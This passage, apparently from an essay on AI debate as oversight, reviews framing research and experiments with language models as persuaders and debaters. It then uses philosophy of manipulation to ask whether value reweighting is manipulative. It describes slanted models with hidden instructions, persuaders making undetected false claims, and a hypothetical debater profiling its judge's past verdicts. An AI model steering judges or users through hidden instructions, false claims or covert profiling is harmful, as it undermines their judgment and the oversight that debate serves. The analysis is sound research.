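The American dispute over capital punishment is a well-known example of a frame that changed over years. For a long time, the two sides argued mainly about whether the state may kill a murderer and whether the threat of execution deters others. In *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence* (2008), Frank Baumgartner, Suzanna De Boef and Amber Boydstun traced newspaper coverage from 1960 onwards. They found that the possibility that courts might mistakenly send innocent people to their deaths became a prominent theme in the late 1990s. Illinois suspended executions in January 2000. Since bringing back the penalty, the state had exonerated 13 people on death row and executed 12.

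American courts imposed more than 300 death sentences a year in the mid-1990s and fewer than 150 in 2005. Baumgartner and colleagues compared the tone of coverage with public opinion and the number of death sentences over time, and argue that the new frame helped cause the decline.

This appears to be reweighting on a national scale. Opponents of the death penalty stopped asking supporters to change their principles and instead stressed a value that supporters already held. Someone can still believe that murderers deserve death and accept that the risk of killing an innocent person counts for more.

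But the innocence frame also came with new facts. DNA tests had proved that some prisoners on death row had not committed the crimes they were convicted of. A supporter who had always known that courts err, but who raised her estimate of the error rate from one in ten thousand to one in fifty, could change her mind about the death penalty without changing the weight she gave to each value. Because the frame and the exonerations arrived together, we can't separate their effects using yearly figures.

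Other things changed in the same years. The murder rate fell steeply during the 1990s, which may have made the public less anxious for severe punishment. More states gave juries the option of life without parole. Prosecutors and jurors decide on death sentences, so a survey of the public would not show whether a frame had reached them. With one observation a year and several trends moving in the same direction, statistical adjustment can make some explanations less likely but can't settle which is right.

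*Persuasion and Resistance* (Mark Peffley and Jon Hurwitz, 2007) offers a partial check through an experiment that randomly varied the wording of a question about the death penalty in a national survey. Some respondents first heard an argument that the penalty is unfair because too many innocent people are being executed. Others heard that it is unfair because most people executed are African American. Black respondents became less supportive of the penalty after either argument. White respondents largely resisted persuasion, and the argument about race made them more supportive.

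Pretreatment could help reconcile the weak response among white respondents with the claim that talk of innocence turned public opinion. The interviews took place in 2000 and 2001, shortly after a surge in coverage of wrongful convictions, so white respondents who were open to the argument might already have accepted it. But pretreatment doesn't fully explain the results, because black respondents had lived through the same coverage and still responded to the argument. They may have found it more believable, given what they knew of how the police and courts treated people like them. If so, the difference between the groups lay partly in belief content.

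The racial argument shows that the direction of an emphasis effect can be hard to predict, because a speaker who makes a consideration stand out can't control what it brings to mind. Peffley and Hurwitz connect the white respondents' reaction to what they believed about the causes of crime among black people. For respondents who blamed those who commit crimes more than the system that tries them, an appeal to fairness apparently brought to mind a consideration the speaker didn't intend.

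Newspaper archives and court records show what skilled advocates emphasise, how long a frame lasts and how opponents respond when the stakes are real. Experiments with random assignment show whether the emphasis made a difference, but they usually test one sentence on one day, with participants who have no real decision to make.

### Arguing openly about weights

In all these disputes, advocates usually shift the weight given to values without saying so. Lincoln–Douglas debate, a one-on-one format in American high schools, requires debaters to argue openly for how much weight each value should get. Its topics are usually about values, such as whether civil disobedience in a democracy is morally justified.

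Each debater conventionally opens by naming a *value* and a *criterion*. The value is what the debater says should matter most in the dispute, such as justice. The criterion is a standard for judging which side better serves that value, such as whether a policy protects individual rights. Arguments about the topic then count only to the extent that they bear on the criterion. Debaters call this pair a framework and may spend much of a round disputing it.

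In the rally example, the debater for the permit might name liberty as the value and the protection of unpopular opinions as the criterion, while the opponent might name personal security and the prevention of serious injury. Each can attack the other's framework directly. The opponent could say that injuries are permanent while a group can always speak another day, and the debater for the permit might reply that an official who can postpone a march can keep postponing it until nobody cares any more. Or the opponent could use the linking move described earlier, accepting liberty as the value and arguing that violent rallies silence residents. Debaters often do this because they don't have to argue over abstractions if they can win on the other side's terms.

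Such a debater states what *w*ᵢ should be in the weighted sum and gives reasons, so an opponent can dispute the weight. If Alice, in the holiday debate, had to say that quiet should count for more than warmth because the traveller has slept badly for months, Bob could reply that the traveller has slept badly because she is cold.

A Lincoln–Douglas judge is supposed to put her own opinions aside and apply whichever framework the debaters have defended better, so a judge who personally ranks safety first may vote for the permit. In an AI debate about values, however, the point is usually to find out what the judge herself would conclude. If AI debate borrowed the Lincoln–Douglas convention without requiring this detachment, each debater would argue for a weighting and the judge would remain free to reject both.

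Debaters who argue openly about which value matters most can still influence the judge through emphasis. A debater can defend liberty as the supreme value in its first speech and then describe the robes and torches, or the gagged dissident, in every later speech. Tournaments record who won but not how much weight the judge would have given each value without the framework debate. Their results therefore can't establish whether the convention makes judges less sensitive to emphasis or gives skilled debaters another way to direct it.

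### Order, the last word and the delay before a verdict

None of this research involved AI debaters, so its lessons for a debate of several rounds are inferences. The condition in which people received both frames together is the closest match to a short debate. If the judge reads the whole exchange in twenty minutes and decides immediately, there is little time to forget the first speech, and the advantage that Chong and Druckman found for the most recent frame should mostly disappear. The advantage could return in a debate that runs over several days, or in one so long that the judge forgets how it began.

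Even if the judge forgets nothing, the last speaker has another advantage, because nobody can answer the final speech. Lincoln–Douglas debate gives the affirmative both the first and last speeches, but offsets this by giving the negative a longer rebuttal. Its judges also disregard new arguments in the closing speeches. That rule works well against surprise factual claims but does little against reweighting, because a debater who returns to free speech for the fifth time has introduced nothing new. Having both debaters submit their closing statements at the same time would be better protection.

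Asking the judge for a provisional verdict after each round would show researchers which speech moved her, but it may also lead her to give more weight to the early speeches. The request resembles the instruction that made people in the Patriot Act experiment evaluate each statement as they read it, and those people gave more weight to what came first. An experimenter could test for this effect by comparing judges who report after every round with judges who report only at the end.

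A delay before the verdict might let the effect of a vivid closing speech wear off. In the invented example, the judge went back from permitting to refusing after one more week. But a delay would also weaken her memory of the facts, and if she had formed her opinion during the debate, she might keep it after forgetting her reasons. She could reread both sides before deciding, preferably in the opposite order.

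The simplest safeguard is to run the same debate twice, reversing the speaking order the second time and using a separate group of judges for each version. If the debaters make the same claims in both versions and the verdicts differ by more than would be expected by chance, the facts can't explain the difference.

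## Experiments with language models as advocates and judges

In most framing experiments, researchers write the messages and everyone in a group reads the same text. A language model can write a new message for each listener and adjust it to her replies. If it can work out what she values, it could stress whichever of her values favours its side. Researchers have tested language models as persuaders in one-to-one conversations and as debaters before human and AI judges. Models can clearly change people's answers to political questions, but it is less clear how much of this change comes from emphasis.

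### Appeals to values and appeals to facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared factual and moral appeals. They had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults, each about one political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. One asked for facts and evidence. Another, called *moral reframing*, asked the model to connect its position with the listener's core moral values. A basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible.

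The information prompt shifted opinion by 10.6 points compared with a control group. The basic prompt, which gave the model no particular strategy for persuading, shifted it by 8.3 points. Moral reframing, which concentrated on the listener's values, did significantly worse than the basic prompt, as did a prompt that asked the model to draw out the listener's views before arguing.

Moral reframing differs from reweighting, though. In the rally example, a model might use linking, by telling someone who prizes order that a permitted march on an agreed route is easier to police than a banned one, or reweighting, by reminding a civil libertarian how much free speech matters to her. The prompt allowed both, and the results don't show which the models used or whether one worked better.

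The model also had to guess what its listener valued, and a wrong guess could lead it to stress a value she cared little about. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the person, such as her initial rating and her explanation of it, but this increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points on average. A debater in a long-running system of debates could learn much more about its judge from her past verdicts, so this result may underestimate how much it would gain from knowing her.

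The prompts changed the amount of information as well as the kind of appeal. With the information prompt, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. This fits Leeper and Slothuus's argument that information causes most of the opinion change that researchers attribute to emphasis.

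But a stream of claims can also change emphasis. Suppose a model gives the judge 25 facts about violence at past rallies and never mentions speech. She learns that rallies are more dangerous than she thought, and she also spends nine minutes thinking about danger. In the weighted sum, her evaluation of safety falls and the weight she gives safety rises. Both changes push her towards refusing the permit.

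### Why more claims persuade

Later experiments support the link between claims and persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI persuaders with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. On ten British policy questions, AI shifted people's ratings by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words at a time and took about a minute and a half.

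The researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed. It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much it could say. The experiment does not test appeals to values, because the researchers told the AI to argue with information throughout.

The human persuaders could choose their own approach, and in 71% of their conversations they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. This is weak evidence about appeals to values, because the comparison combines three different approaches and because the persuaders chose which to use. A persuader might turn to values only after noticing that facts weren't working.

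Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, listeners may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a given listener is receptive to. The last is the closest to reweighting. If each claim has a 5% chance of touching on something that would sway a listener, the chance that at least one does is about 46% with 12 claims and about 85% with 37. The model can then find a consideration that matters to her without knowing her values in advance. We can't tell from the experiments whether the successful claim taught her something or reminded her of something she already knew.

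The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false. These conversations had no opponent who could have pointed out the false ones. But checking for accuracy would not rule out a true claim that mainly draws attention to one value.

In another experiment, participants talked to either an AI or a professional canvasser and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 15 pence more per person than the canvassers did. Amsalem and Zoizner's meta-analysis found that framing has a negligible effect on behaviour, which suggests that a judge might resist a debater when her verdict has real consequences. The donations give some reason to doubt this, although the stakes were small and the AI argued mainly with facts about what a donation could achieve.

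Most of the change in attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. As with the Patriot Act frames, the effects could have faded because people forgot the facts or because the change in how they weighed values was temporary.

### Slanted models and a city budget

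*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing emphasis. In the study, 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, talked to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Hidden instructions made the model conservative, liberal or neutral. In one task, participants acted as the mayor of a city and divided its remaining funds among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. The model commented on each participant's proposed budget and discussed it with them before they submitted a final version.

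Democrats who talked to the conservative model moved an average of 5.5 percentage points of the budget to veterans and 3.0 to public safety, taking 5.7 from education and 2.7 from welfare. Republicans who talked to the liberal model took 6.6 points from public safety and added 5.0 to education. A fixed budget resembles the weighted sum because anything added to one item has to come from another, so the model could reduce the share for public safety by talking only about education.

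Fisher and colleagues then looked at how the models had argued, using GPT-4 to label the conversations and people to check a sample of the labels. The slanted and neutral models did not differ significantly in their persuasion techniques. All of them relied heavily on appeals to values, appeals to authority, oversimplified consequences and repetition. But they framed their arguments differently. For example, the conservative model often stressed citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal model talked about an equitable society and vulnerable residents.

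The experiment doesn't show that the frames changed how participants allocated the money, although the result looks like emphasis framing. The researchers randomly assigned the model's political slant and identified the frames afterwards. The slant also affected what the model recommended, and 48% of participants asked for its opinion on the allocation. Participants who copied a suggested budget would produce the same result without reconsidering how much they valued safety or education. The paper also describes the liberal model's frames inconsistently. The results section lists fairness and economics as the most distinctive themes, but the discussion lists economics and health.

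About 54% of the participants who talked to a slanted model noticed the slant, and the model seemed to influence them as much as it influenced the others. The judge of an AI debate may therefore be swayed by the debaters' emphasis even when the judge knows that both are advocates. The finding is tentative, because the sample was small for this comparison and those who noticed the slant may have differed from the rest in other ways.

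### Moral questions before a model judge

All these persuaders argued without an opponent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, held debates on questions with no answer key. They began with 300 questions. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on her creation after realising that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. A minority were questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

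The debaters were four models: o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Before the debates, the researchers asked each model every question several times, in different wordings. They dropped any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145. This made the models' beliefs easier to identify, but it may also have removed the questions on which emphasis matters most, because a debater's choice of emphasis could probably change an answer that a paraphrase can change.

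The researchers also grouped the dilemmas by the values in conflict. When keeping a promise meant breaking the law, for instance, the models consistently chose to obey the law. These choices measure the debaters' value priorities but not those of the judge, a smaller model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers did not test this way.

Before a debate, a model read a description of the judge and then chose which side to defend. The researchers wrote these descriptions to conflict with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty above retribution read that its judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models switched sides much more often with such a description than without one, so they evidently used the judge's values to decide what to argue.

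The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not receive the vindictive personality described to the debaters and had instructions to be objective. The debaters' opening prompts told them to convince the judge in the description, so they may have appealed to values that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not hold. The verdicts therefore can't show how well a debater can exploit a judge's actual values.

Some debaters won much more often than others. When both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers summarised such results with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The difference between two debaters' ratings, *E*₁ and *E*₂, gives the chance that the first beats the second:

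P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9. This difference implies that o3 should win about 64% of the debates between them, close to the 61% it won.

Every model had a higher rating when it argued for the answer it had given beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the ratings may also have been higher because the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. One dilemma asks whether a court judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and most models presumably agree on the answer. Suppose that, whatever the debaters say, the AI judge has an 85% chance of picking the answer it already favours, and that this answer matches a debater's own belief on 90% of questions. When the debater argues for its belief, it wins (.9 × .85) + (.1 × .15) = 78% of the time,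 even if it argues no better for that belief than against it.

The judge tended to give the same answer to a question each time. Across 24 verdicts on the same question, with different debaters and argument orders, it gave its more common answer 84.5% of the time on average. A judge that tossed a coin would reach about 58%. When the judge questioned a single consultant, the figure was 77.7% across eight verdicts, compared with about 64% for coin tosses. The judge was therefore more consistent when it heard both sides. This fits the finding that an opponent reduces the effect of a frame on people, although the debaters here varied their whole arguments, not just their emphasis.

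When the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying, it won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. It could both rebut that argument and be the last to direct the judge's attention, so the result doesn't show which of these helped.

Carro and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare individual arguments. It preferred the ones that debaters had written against their own beliefs, rating them as clearer, more relevant and better supported, but these arguments tended to lose the debates. In Chong and Druckman's experiments, frames that people had rated as strong in a pretest usually won. The two results are not directly comparable, because GPT-5-chat did not judge the debates and saw the arguments outside them. Still, an experimenter who wants to match two AI debaters' frames for strength should pretest them on the same kind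 of judge that the debate will use.

### Debates about checkable claims

Other debate experiments used questions with known answers. They can't show how a judge weighs her values, but they show how much an opponent protects her initial view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about matters such as how well cloth masks work. In some sessions the judges heard two GPT-4o debaters, and in others they questioned a GPT-4o consultant that argued for the right answer half the time.

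Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. The opponent in debate seems to have made these judges less likely to be persuaded to abandon a correct answer. For the sceptical judges, the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

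People who are sceptical about masks may also care more about personal liberty and less about public health. A debate might have changed how they weighed those values as well as what they believed. Rahman and colleagues sorted people by their beliefs about COVID-19 and did not report how much weight those people gave to either value. The task was to say whether a factual claim was true, so the verdicts might not have shown a change in those weights.

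The later experiments by Carro and colleagues on science and technology, in which debate helped human judges, also tested AI judges. The results depended heavily on the model. Without any instructions about what to believe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Google's much smaller Gemma-3-4b fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

In another test, the researchers told AI judges to start from either a true or a false general belief about a topic. For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect depended on whether it heard one side or both:

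| Starting belief | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after one consultant |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |

After a debate, the judge was slightly closer to its starting belief, whether that belief was true or false. After questioning one consultant, it moved away from that belief in both cases. This resembles Sniderman and Theriault's account of people who hear both sides, except that the researchers had given this judge a factual belief. They had also told it to answer from an assigned perspective, so it may have been following instructions instead of weighing the arguments. Other models behaved differently. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a false belief, a debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%.

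Conferring after a debate did not make seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate (50.9% before, 48.1% after). Panels of different models, which also had different demographic descriptions, improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Human judges who had read the same debate gained nothing by conferring, which agrees with what Druckman and Nelson found when everyone in a discussion group had read the same article. If a debater's emphasis causes the same error in every copy of a model, adding more copies to the panel is unlikely to correct it.

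### What the researchers measured

None of these experiments isolates reweighting, because none held the facts fixed while varying only the emphasis and measuring how much each value counted for the judge. The experiments on debates with checkable answers measured beliefs carefully but did not need to measure values. The studies of moral and political questions recorded what people or models decided, but not how much weight they gave each value.

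| Study | Who heard the arguments | Checkable answers? | What the researchers recorded about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | People | No | Agreement with a policy; for some, background and how important the issue was to them |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | People | No | Agreement with a policy; donations |
| Fisher and colleagues | People | No | Party, opinions and budgets |
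| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | One AI model | No | Verdicts |
| Rahman and colleagues | People and AI models | Yes | Factual beliefs and confidence |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | People and AI models | Yes | Factual beliefs and confidence |

The importance rating in the 2025 persuasion experiments concerned the issue as a whole, so it doesn't measure the weight a person gave to each value. Someone can say the rally matters a great deal to her without revealing whether she is thinking of speech or safety.

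### A small experiment on reweighting

Three groups of judges would be enough for a first test. All the judges first read the same list of facts about the rally, such as the size of the group holding it, the route, the police plan and the number of injuries at the group's last march. An AI debater then argues for the permit. It must mention every fact once and may not add any others.

| Group | The debater for the permit | The opponent |
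|---|---|---|
| Even | Gives free speech and public safety equal space | None |
| Stressed | Opens with free speech and returns to it in every turn | None |
| Answered | Stresses free speech in the same way | Stresses public safety, using the same facts |

Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of emphasis without a reply. Comparing the *answered* group with the *even* group shows whether an opponent's reply restores the original weights. The experimenter should prepare several transcripts for each group so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good speech. In the *answered* group, the opponent should speak last in half of the debates.

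To measure the weights, the experimenter could use the hypothetical marches suggested earlier, with a dozen before the debate and a dozen more afterwards. Each description gives a score for how much a refusal would restrict the group's speech (*S*) and another for how dangerous the march would be (*D*). The judge rates her support for a permit in each case, and the experimenter estimates:

support = *a* + *b*₁*S* − *b*₂*D*

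Here *a* is a constant, *b*₁ is how much her support rises with each extra point of restriction, and *b*₂ is how much it falls with each extra point of danger. The relative weight of speech is *b*₁ / (*b*₁ + *b*₂). If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are both .30 before the debate, and .36 and .24 afterwards, the weight of speech rises from .5 to .6. The weight depends on the scales for *S* and *D*, so the change matters more than the starting value. A dozen answers would give only a rough estimate for one person, but the group averages would be more precise.

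Each description states the danger, so a judge's weight on safety should not change merely because she now thinks the original rally is riskier. The experimenter should still ask her, before and after, how likely an injury is at that rally. If the judges in the *stressed* group give speech more weight but their estimates of injury stay the same, emphasis has changed the weights.

As before, the judges' answers to a few questions about clinic protests and online threats would show whether their general priorities had changed. Asking again a week later would help distinguish a lasting change from the effect of free speech still being on their minds.

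The questions before the debate remind every judge of both values, so half of each group could skip them. The experimenter can still compare the randomly assigned groups' weights after the debate. The answers of judges who are questioned both times would show any shifts in opposite directions that cancel out in the average.

The number of judges an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% level, an experimenter needs about 15.7/*d*² judges in each group. If *d* is 0.41, the average effect of framing in Amsalem and Zoizner's meta-analysis, about 94 judges per group would be enough. If *d* is 0.18, their average when people also received a competing frame, each group would need about 480. Many of those frames contained new information, so emphasis alone may have a smaller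 effect and require more judges.

The same test would be much cheaper with AI judges. The experimenter could also ask one copy of a model the questions about weights before the debate and ask a fresh copy after it, so that the first set of questions could not influence the second set of answers. But running one model a thousand times is more like interviewing one person a thousand times than surveying a thousand people, so the experimenter would need several different models, and should first check that each gives similar weights when the questions are reworded. The experiment would still need human judges to show how emphasis affects people, since the same debates helped people but made some models less accurate.

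## Whether reweighting is persuasion or manipulation

The three-group experiment could show that a debater's emphasis had changed how much weight a judge gives free speech in the rally case, but not whether the debater had done anything wrong. Lawyers, campaigners and friends all try to get people to dwell on one side of a question, and much of this is ordinary persuasion. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Reweighting is hard to classify because the judge hears nothing false and decides by values she already holds.

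### The case for calling it persuasion

Druckman defends people who respond to emphasis. Emphasis framing doesn't violate preference invariance, his first test of a competent citizen, but he also requires that a citizen's preferences not result from manipulation by political elites. The second test is harder to apply. Scholars have variously defined a manipulated preference as one that rests on biased information, one that the person would not have with the best information, or one that works against her interests. An observer usually can't establish any of these without knowing what the person would have preferred in other circumstances. Druckman avoids this problem by asking how frames work, because people have no defence against frames that work automatically.

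The fear that frames manipulate people owes much to experiments like one by Higgins, Rholes and Jones in 1977. Participants memorised either flattering words such as "adventurous" or unflattering ones such as "reckless". Then, in what they thought was a separate study, they judged a man who had driven in a demolition derby. Those who had memorised the flattering words judged him more favourably. Druckman points out that participants in such experiments don't hear a speaker discuss an issue. He reads the Klan studies as evidence that people think deliberately about which value matters more.

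People also reject some frames. In an experiment by Kimberly Gross that Druckman describes, participants read an article that blamed the 1992 Los Angeles riots either on individuals or on social conditions. Unprejudiced readers rejected the version that blamed individuals and became more liberal on race and welfare. Weak frames also tend to lose to strong ones, so a judge seems able to reject much of a debater's emphasis.

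A frame can also help a judge see what is relevant. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2020 Twitter exchange. *The Economist* wrote that 91% of Americans viewed the US Postal Service favourably despite its billions in losses. A reader answered that a service costs money but doesn't lose it, and that nobody describes the military as losing $750 billion a year. The answer adds little new information, but someone who had been judging the post office as a business may now doubt that profit is the right test. A debater who points out that a policing problem is also a question of free speech can help a judge in the same way.

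Flusberg and colleagues list "value reweighting" among the mechanisms of framing, and they regard framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. This is a good defence of frames that inform people, but a weaker one of reweighting in a debate, where the judge should learn nothing from what an advocate emphasises, because the advocate was assigned a side. If the emphasis changes her verdict anyway, someone defending reweighting has to argue that she is now thinking better about what she already knew.

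Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca suggest how this could happen in *The New Rhetoric* (1958). A speaker who selects something and sets it before an audience gives it what they call *presence*. They consider this an essential part of arguing, because people neglect what isn't in front of them. They retell a story about a king who sees an ox on its way to sacrifice, pities it and orders a sheep killed instead. He admits he could see the ox but not the sheep. Someone who described the sheep to him would give him no new facts, but might lead him to treat the two animals more evenly. But someone who wanted to save the ox would only have to keep talking about it.

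The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that a person can rationally value the same act differently under two descriptions. In one of his examples, a goddess will not let Agamemnon's fleet sail to Troy until he sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon prefers obeying the goddess to failing his fleet, and prefers failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, although he knows that obeying the goddess and murdering his daughter are the same act. A judge may likewise see a permit both as protecting a right and as putting residents in danger. But Bermúdez is defending people who keep both descriptions in mind, so his argument gives little support to a debater who tries to make the judge see only one.

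A debater can't offer the judge a neutral description of the rally, but this doesn't entitle it to pick whichever description will sway her most. Some defenders of deliberate framing argue that it can't be manipulative because every description has to select something, and even a plain list of facts has a first item. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers with the case of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but he takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out of the door, making the rival late for the interview. He is still to blame for bumping his rival out of the door, even though some bumping was inevitable.

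### Four debaters against the permit

The defence of emphasis fits some speeches better than others. Imagine four debaters, each of which argues that the city should refuse the permit.

The *open* debater says that safety should count for more than usual in this case. It argues that the route passes a hospital entrance and someone could die if an ambulance is blocked, while the group can speak somewhere else next week. The *selective* debater accurately describes the dangers of the march and mentions nothing else.

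The *vivid* debater knows that one bystander broke an arm in the group's last forty marches. It never claims that such injuries are common, but it describes the broken arm and the screaming in every turn. The *profiling* debater has a file on the judge's past verdicts, and danger to children seems to sway her more than anything else, so it talks about the school on the route. If public spending had seemed to sway her most, it would have talked about the cost of policing.

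Each of them could lower the weight the judge gives speech from .6 to .5, which is enough to make her refuse the permit. An experimenter who measured only her weights could not tell the four speeches apart, so the size of the shift doesn't show whether a debater manipulated her.

### Getting round the judge's reason

On one common view, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this describes subliminal advertising as people imagine it. None of the four debaters does this, because the judge listens to each speech, understands it and decides. A looser version treats any non-rational influence as manipulation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would include graphic warnings about smoking, some appeals to the Golden Rule, and dressing up for a job interview.

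In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) examines the more plausible claim that a manipulator must either bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities. In one of his examples of subversion, which closely resembles reweighting, officials want a law that will consolidate their power, so they frighten the public through the media and then present the law as a security measure. The frightened citizens give disproportionate weight to safety and let the law pass. The vivid debater does something similar if its story makes the judge too afraid to think clearly about the permit.

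A manipulator can also exploit an existing weakness. In another of Gorin's cases, a doctor wants a ninety-year-old patient to stop demanding an expensive treatment. He tells her truthfully that 10% of patients don't survive it, instead of saying that 90% survive, and she decides that it is too risky. She believes in doing everything possible to extend her life, so he has used the wording to lead her away from her own aim.

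This is harder to show in the judge's case. The patient's one overriding aim determines which choice serves her better. But the judge has two conflicting aims, and her general ranking of them doesn't determine how much each should count here. Without a standard for the right weights, we can't say that emphasis has led her away from them.

Gorin rejects the claim that manipulation must bypass or subvert reason, because he thinks people can manipulate others using only good reasons. He imagines a presidential candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on that issue. She finds out from pollsters which other policies are popular, argues well for them and wins. Those policies may even be the right ones, in which case the voters have responded correctly to good reasons. Gorin still thinks she manipulated them, because she chose her reasons only for their effect.

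The profiling debater resembles Green, since it would have used whatever argument the file recommended. But Green seems to act wrongly partly because she hides what she will do in office, which most of her voters oppose. Everyone knows that the debater wants the city to refuse the permit, and it conceals only how it chose its argument. Someone could therefore agree with Gorin about Green and still think that the profiling debater only knows its audience well.

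### Influence the judge cannot see

Manipulation may consist in hiding how one influences somebody. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early version of this account in 1981, and *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) sets out its four conditions. The first is that the manipulator changes the person's tastes, values or choices, her reasons for them, or the weight of those reasons in her decision, so the account explicitly covers reweighting. The manipulator must also limit or structure her alternatives, for instance by withholding information, and the person must either not know or not understand how this affects her choice.

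Ware's last condition is that we would normally hold a moral agent in the manipulator's position responsible for the results. We can therefore apply the condition to an AI debater without first deciding whether the debater is a moral agent.

The open debater doesn't manipulate on this account, since it states the weighting it wants. The profiling debater probably does, because the judge doesn't know about the file. The vivid debater is harder to classify. The judge can hear that it keeps returning to the broken arm, but she may not realise how much this has changed the weight she gives the danger in her verdict. Ware's phrase about not understanding the influence would apply to her. By that standard, though, much ordinary speech is manipulative, because people rarely understand exactly how a conversation has influenced them.

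Some philosophers say instead that the manipulator hides their intention. This account fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while planning to destroy him. It hardly applies to a debate in which all four debaters openly want the judge to refuse the permit.

Influence also doesn't seem to need to be hidden to count as manipulation. Noggle points out that people can notice nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips and still give in to them. So even if the judge were told about the file, the speech about the school might still manipulate her. In the city budget experiment, people who noticed that a model was slanted seemed to follow it about as much as people who didn't.

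### Attention out of proportion

Noggle himself treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. A liar tricks someone into a false belief, and Noggle thinks a manipulator may also trick someone into an inappropriate emotion or into paying attention to the wrong things. In *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), he applies this to people who steer others by making some feature of a choice more noticeable. He counts this as manipulation if it makes a fact more noticeable than its true relevance and importance to the decision justify, but not if it only highlights a fact that is true and important.

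This account applies most directly to reweighting, because it concerns salience and doesn't require a false statement. It also explains why a vivid warning about smoking can be acceptable. Smoking kills many people, and a picture of a diseased lung may bring a smoker's attention closer to what the danger deserves. The vivid debater's story about one injury in forty marches probably moves the judge's attention further from what that danger deserves.

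But "out of proportion" could mean two things. The judge may come to believe that injuries are likely, when the record suggests that about 2.5% of the group's marches end in one. An opponent can correct that false belief. Or she may remember the right figure and still let the broken arm dominate her verdict. A critic who calls the emphasis disproportionate in that case can't show it from the record, and needs some account of how much weight she ought to give safety.

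The same difficulty applies to the selective debater. A speech only about the dangers may correct the judge's attention if they are serious and she had overlooked them, but may distort it if she had already thought hard about them. A transcript alone therefore can't show whether the debater tricked her.

Philosophers also disagree about whose standard of proportion matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Noggle's 1996 account uses the manipulator's own standard, while others, such as Jason Hanna, prefer an objective one. On Noggle's account, a debater that sincerely thinks the broken arm deserves six turns isn't manipulating anyone, even if it is badly wrong. The objective standard suits AI debate better. A debater assigned its side may have no view of how much attention the arm deserves, and a judge who has lost her sense of proportion needs help whatever the debater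 thought.

Some philosophers count pressure as manipulation too, because trickery doesn't cover everything that people call manipulation. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient agrees to take a drug because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he refuses. None of the four debaters pressures the judge in this way, and Noggle finds that changes in salience don't appear manipulative on the pressure view. A debater would come closer to pressure if it told the judge that everyone who reads her verdict will blame her for the next injury.

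### Why the debater chose that speech

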